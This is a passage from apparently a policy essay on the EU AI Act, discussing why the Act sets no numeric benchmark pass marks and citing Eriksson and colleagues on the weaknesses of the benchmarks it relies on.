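A good argument for leaving out numbers is that a fixed pass mark on a named benchmark would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models to reach it. The right pass mark also depends on the use, since accuracy that is adequate for sorting job applications may be far too low for surgery. But without a number, a developer can choose both the test and the pass mark, at least until a standard or a regulator restricts that choice. Eriksson and colleagues write that the Act relies on benchmarks in several places, including to decide which general models pose systemic risks, although many benchmarks are poorly documented or don't measure what they are supposed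 to.
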